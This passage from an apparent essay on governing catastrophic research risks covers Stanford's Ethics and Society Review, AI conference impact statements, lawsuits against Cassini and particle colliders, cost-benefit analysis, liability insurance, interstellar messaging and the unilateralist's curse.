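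The evidence should change people's estimates by a moderate amount. Suppose someone had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent, and thought an incident like this twice as likely in a world heading for one. The odds would rise from 1:99 to 2:99, or about 2 per cent. Someone who had expected such incidents either way would hardly change their estimate. But even a sceptic's starting estimate of one in a million, far below any in the surveys, would still imply an expected harm of at least 8,000 deaths.

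## Funding reviews, courts and other ways to make researchers prepare

Biosafety committees, quarantine rules and AI capability thresholds each cover one field, and most appeared only after someone in that field had warned of a danger. The next danger may come from a field without such rules. A few checks apply to research of any kind. A funder can withhold money, a conference can refuse a paper, a court can forbid an experiment, and a government can regulate the work or make its owners pay for damage. Early checks can change a project more, because researchers are less willing to alter it once they have spent years on it.

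### Ethics review as a condition of funding

American universities already have committees, called institutional review boards, that examine research on people. These boards protect a study's participants but not the rest of society, and under federal policy they are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying what the researchers learn. Many boards decline to review AI projects that have no human participants.

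Stanford University created an Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap. As Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR*, everyone who applies to one of the university's AI funding programmes must write a statement, usually about a page long, describing the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and how the design will reduce them. After the programme chooses the proposals it would like to fund, at least two faculty members read each proposal, one from the project's broad field and one from another. They score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments, and the review panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases. It can approve a project, send it back with questions or, as a last resort, advise against funding it. The programme makes the final decision but releases no money until the review is complete.

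In its first year the panel considered 41 proposals. It sent back all six of the large ones and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. For 26 of the small proposals, panel members raised problems that the applicants had not mentioned.

In a survey answered by researchers from 23 of the small projects, 58 per cent of respondents said the process had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again. In interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a specific change they had made, although one of them was thinking of rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Another said the panel's comments on data collection came too late because the project already had its data. These are self-reports, and some of the researchers had applied to the programme because it included the review, so the true effect may be smaller.

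The results provide little information about catastrophes, because the panel mostly discussed harm to minority groups, the choice of people to consult, and misuse, and nobody had to estimate a probability. One team that planned to develop AI models for interpreting satellite images argued that its work would add little to the risk of mass surveillance, since authoritarian states could already gather the data. Panel members pointed out that this relied on an assumption about what such states would find useful, but they approved the project without asking for a reply.

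Early applicants at Stanford tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the university began requiring them to say what they would do about it. A funder worried about a catastrophe should also ask for both an estimate of its probability and a plan for dealing with it, because even a very low probability may exceed the acceptable limit.

Most funders give applicants little reason to be frank about risks. The US National Science Foundation judges proposals partly on their "broader impacts", but *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) notes that funders' criteria tend to mention only benefits. An applicant who describes a possible disaster may lose to one who doesn't. A separate review after the merit decision, as at Stanford, partly avoids this problem. However, neither that kind of review nor NIH's recombinant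 DNA guidelines binds a company that pays for its own research.

### Impact statements at publication

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, both good and bad. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) reports that the official guidance was limited and that researchers were unsure how anyone would assess their statements. In a sample of 300 statements, researchers discussed subjects including privacy, jobs and the environment, and differed in how specific and how certain they were about the consequences. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, later published a dataset of all 1,898 statements so that others could compare them.

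In 2021, after one year, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist and published ethics guidelines. That year it accepted several papers only on condition that their authors dealt with ethical concerns, and rejected one on ethical grounds.

At ICLR, another AI conference, reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied whether these flags changed the research. They found 1,857 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn, traced 446 of them to later public versions, and compared these with the original submissions.

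| What changed in the later version | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 |
| Mainly the wording | 153 |
| Procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 |
| Methods, such as data or tests | 5 |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 |

In 83 per cent of cases, the authors left the disputed part of the research unchanged. Some had promised changes while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those changes after the rejection. Nishi and colleagues suggest requiring authors to tell the next conference about earlier flags, and having conferences examine research plans before the experiments begin.

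In most of the 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues read in full, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern, and some flags were probably mistaken, so the 83 per cent is not a count of ignored dangers. The study also leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. But it supports the objection, already clear from the H5N1 dispute, that publication is a late stage to ask for precautions.

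### Suits to stop an experiment

A court can forbid a risky step before it happens by issuing an injunction. In 1997 opponents of NASA's Cassini probe to Saturn sued in Hawaii to prevent its launch. Cassini carried 33 kilograms of plutonium-238 to power its instruments, and two years later it was due to pass within 500 miles of the Earth to gain speed. If it came in too low, it would burn up and spread plutonium dust around the world. Inhaling the dust can cause cancer.

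NASA estimated that the chance of this was below one in a million and that it would kill about 5,000 people, so the expected harm was at most 0.005 deaths. One critic, a retired professor of radiological physics, thought that 40 million people might die, which at NASA's probability would mean up to 40 expected deaths.

The probability was also open to doubt. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, by the law professor Eric Johnson, reports that NASA put the chance of an accident through a software error at 3 in a trillion, and through a navigation design mistake at 7 in 10 billion. Cassini passed the Earth safely in August 1999. A few weeks later NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because of a software mistake over units, which Ord and colleagues cite. That loss is hard to reconcile with a figure of 3 in a trillion, though one loss can't tell us the right figure for Cassini.

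The Cassini suit failed, as did suits against particle colliders. Walter Wagner, whose letter to *Scientific American* had started the alarm about Brookhaven, sued over that laboratory's collider in 1999 and 2000. In 2008 he and the writer Luis Sancho asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider. The court dismissed the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*, later that year for lack of jurisdiction.

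Wagner appealed, and in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that he had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case. A plaintiff must show a credible threat of injury, and the judges considered his fear speculative. They added that the US government was only an observer at CERN, so an order against it would not stop the machine. CERN was not a party because Wagner had never properly served it with the lawsuit. The American courts therefore never examined the safety reports.

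Germany is a member of CERN, so a German court could not dismiss the matter as easily. A German woman living in Zurich asked the courts to make her government press for lower collision energies until someone had disproved the warnings by experiment. Her case reached the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG 2010), which set a strict standard. It held that the larger the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and that a disaster of "apocalyptic" size must be practically ruled out according to current science. But the state need not refute every warning. Anyone who wants it to intervene must give a coherent account of how the harm would come about, and the court rejected her case because she had not done so.

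### Whether judges are competent to decide

The German judges also declined to assess the physics themselves, because courts cannot settle a scientific controversy and the constitution leaves that assessment to the government. A court can check whether the government has consulted the available knowledge and obtained an expert analysis. The judges reasoned that stopping an experiment whenever experts had failed to disprove a purely theoretical objection would make large physics experiments impossible.

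Johnson thinks judges can do more without settling the physics. They can consider how new the theory is, how many steps the argument has, how good the data are and how often similar statements have proved wrong. They can also ask whether the reviewers were in a hurry or had something to gain. Lawyers for each side would question the experts, which could expose facts that people inside a laboratory prefer not to notice. Johnson argues more broadly that agencies judge their own experiments poorly because their staff believe in the work and depend on it. By 2016 Brookhaven had run its collider beyond the ten years first planned, tried nuclei other than gold and greatly increased the number of collisions, with no new safety assessment.

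The Brookhaven case gives Johnson's view some support. With 6 billion people alive, the first safety review's "comfortable" bound of one in 10,000 allowed for up to 600,000 expected deaths. A judge could have worked this out by simple multiplication and asked for better evidence before the machine started.

A flaw in a safety report is not itself evidence of danger, so it is less clear what a judge should do after finding one. A court deciding on an injunction normally weighs the harm to each side and the plaintiff's chance of being right. *The Black Hole Case* points out that this method starts to fail when the alleged harm is the end of the world, since almost any chance of it would outweigh the cost of a delay. The German requirement of a coherent account would keep out most cranks. In the remaining cases, a short injunction while independent reviewers check the safety argument seems better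 than a permanent ban or a dismissal.

The independence of a safety assessment matters because courts usually rely on whatever assessment exists. After a later German ruling against the collider's opponents, the justice ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia said that CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008 showed a hazard to be "impossible", according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*. That conclusion was almost certainly right, but it came from CERN, which wanted to run the collider.

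### Cost-benefit analysis in government agencies

Regulators can deal with a danger before anyone sues. In the United States, a White House office reviews every significant regulation based on its estimated costs and benefits. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, calls uncertain disasters a major blind spot of this system. The standard techniques work when analysts can estimate the probabilities of the outcomes reasonably well. When they can't, an agency may leave the worst outcome out of the total, which treats its probability as zero.

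Discounting causes further trouble. Analysts usually count a future loss as smaller than the same loss today, by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 3 per cent a year, a billion deaths in 200 years' time count as

1,000,000,000 / 1.03<sup>200</sup> ≈ 2.7 million

deaths today. LawAI, a legal research institute, has recommended a rate of zero for irreversible effects, along with more attention to catastrophic risks and future generations.

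Another proposal adapts the rules for environmental impact statements. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) offers model wording that would require agencies to consider unlikely catastrophes if "credible scientific evidence" supports the analysis and it does not rest on pure conjecture. This would exclude unfounded predictions of the end of the world. Depending on how strictly officials interpreted "credible", it might also exclude a danger like mirror bacteria in the early years, when a few biologists had a plausible mechanism but almost no data.

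Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, thinks the main problem is the procedure, not the method. The White House office examines rules that an agency has decided to propose. If an agency ignores a danger, there is no proposal to analyze, even though doing nothing may be the most important decision. Livermore wants the office to lead a regular review of catastrophic risks and what the government could do about them.

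Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending on these risks, even without counting future generations. US agencies value each prevented death at about $10 million. Removing a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that would kill all 340 million Americans would prevent 340 expected deaths, so it would be worth roughly $3.4 billion.

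Tokson (2024) argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that governments may still need to act now on dangers that nobody can quantify. But *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* warns that simply ruling out the worst case may also rule out large benefits, or "miracles", which research is more likely than most activities to produce. Livermore's review would at least make an agency openly compare the possible catastrophe with the possible benefits.

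### Liability and compulsory insurance

If researchers had to pay for any damage they caused, they would have a reason to take precautions nobody had ordered. Under strict liability, a person who brings something dangerous onto their land must pay for the damage if it escapes, even if they were careful. The rule comes from an 1868 English case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine.

Insurance would give an outsider a financial stake in a laboratory's safety. An insurer has to estimate the risk to set a price, and can charge less for a safer laboratory. A 1957 law requires American nuclear power stations to carry insurance and limits the total that victims can claim.

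The estimates for altered influenza viruses show how this might work. At the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, a laboratory would cause 200 expected deaths a year. If each death counts as $10 million, a fair premium would be $2 billion a year, more than any such laboratory could afford. At Fouchier's probability, with the same toll of 2 million deaths in a pandemic, it would be

3 × 10<sup>-11</sup> × 2,000,000 × $10,000,000 = $600.

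An insurer could make money by selling Fouchier a policy if it believed him, but would refuse if it believed his critics. This would put a price on the dispute and give someone other than the virologists a reason to investigate it.

But no insurer could pay for a pandemic that killed 2 million people, which would cost $20 trillion on this valuation. After a disaster that killed everyone, nobody would be left to claim or pay. Suppose the policy covered only the first $1 billion. If the insurer accepted Lipsitch and Inglesby's low figure of a one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic each year, it would expect to pay $100,000 a year, or 1/20,000 of the expected harm. The laboratory could lower its premium by preventing ordinary accidents, but the premium would barely reflect the harm from a pandemic.

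Victims of smaller disasters may also be unable to prove who harmed them. In 1964 a failed satellite launch scattered about a kilogram of plutonium-238 through the upper atmosphere. Johnson estimates, by scaling down NASA's figures for Cassini, that the plutonium caused about 152 cancer deaths. Nobody can tell these apart from the millions of other cancer deaths, so no family could have sued successfully. The US government is also immune from most suits over decisions it has left to an agency's discretion.

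A fee paid in advance would avoid the problem of bankruptcy. If a laboratory had to pay a fee equal to the full expected harm each year before starting work, it would stop any project worth less to it than the fee. But a government official would still have to decide whether to charge $600 or $2 billion, and would face the same scientific dispute as a judge.

### Messages to other civilisations

Some risky acts need little money and no permission. In November 1974 astronomers used the radio telescope at Arecibo, Puerto Rico, to send a coded picture towards a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. The British astronomer Martin Ryle protested afterwards that it might be dangerous to reveal our existence to whoever was listening.

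In 1989 astronomers who search for alien signals agreed on voluntary principles for what to do if they found one. Nobody was to reply without international consultation, but the principles didn't cover messages sent unprompted. Between 1999 and 2008 the Russian radio engineer Alexander Zaitsev sent several such messages from a radar in Crimea to stars much nearer than Arecibo's target.

The draft principles of 2007 and the 2015 appeal for a worldwide discussion did not prevent the next message. In October 2017 the group METI International and a Spanish music festival used a radar near Tromsø, Norway, to send short pieces of music and a mathematics lesson to a star about 12 light years away. A reply could not arrive before about 2042. In 2022 a team led by a NASA scientist published the design for a longer message but did not send it. As of 2026, no binding international rule requires anyone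 to consult others before sending a message.

Supporters of sending messages say that Earth has leaked radio and radar signals for decades, and that an advanced civilisation could detect life here from the oxygen in the air. Zaitsev added that if every civilisation only listened, none would hear anything. Critics answer that most broadcasts are far weaker than a beam aimed at one star. The disaster critics fear could happen only if someone were in range, hostile, able to harm us from a great distance and not already aware of us, and no specialist can check any of these conditions.

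The danger of sending messages to other stars is probably very small, but waiting would also do little harm. Each exchange of messages with a star 12 light years away takes about 25 years, so a few years of consultation beforehand would make little difference. Even a tiny reduction in risk can justify a delay that does almost no harm. Consultation might not reduce the risk at all, since the participants would have no better evidence than the astronomers do. It would mainly ensure that one group's opinion did not settle the question for everyone.

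### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this matters even when everyone means well. Suppose that sending a message would be a mistake, and that ten independent groups are able to send one. Each examines the question carefully but has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, so the chance that at least one sends the message is

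1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.65.

Even if each of the ten groups is right nine times out of ten, one of them will probably send the message. The most optimistic group decides for all ten, and it is also the most likely to have misjudged the danger. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who has most overestimated the item's value.

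The combined chance of a mistake would fall to 10 per cent only if each group cut its own to about 1 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues instead propose a principle of conformity, under which groups give some weight to what the others think before acting alone. The groups might share their evidence, take a vote or leave the decision to a common body. The best rule depends on which mistake is most important to avoid. The table assumes that each group also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly opposing a good project.

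| Rule for ten groups | Chance that a bad project goes ahead | Chance that a good project is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group may go ahead | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| At least six must agree | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| All ten must agree | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

Giving every group a veto therefore creates the opposite problem, and a vote is much better than either extreme. These figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently. Astronomers read the same papers, though, and may overlook the same things. If all ten groups always made the same mistake, the chance of sending a bad message would be only 10 per cent, but a vote would not lower it.

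Conformity can also do harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history does not clearly support their principle. People who acted against the general opinion have sometimes been right, and Robert Pollack insisted that Berg stop his tumour-virus experiment without first seeking other scientists' agreement. But a warning is easier to withdraw than a radio signal. It seems sensible to let individuals speak up or hold back on their own judgement, and to require agreement only for irreversible steps that could harm everyone.

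For messages to the stars, such a rule might not need a treaty. Few transmitters are powerful enough, and public agencies pay for most of them, including the radar near Tromsø. Those agencies could require a consultation before anyone uses their equipment to send a message. This would be easier now than later, because cheaper transmitters would increase the number of possible senders. With twenty groups instead of ten, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises from 65 to 88 per cent.
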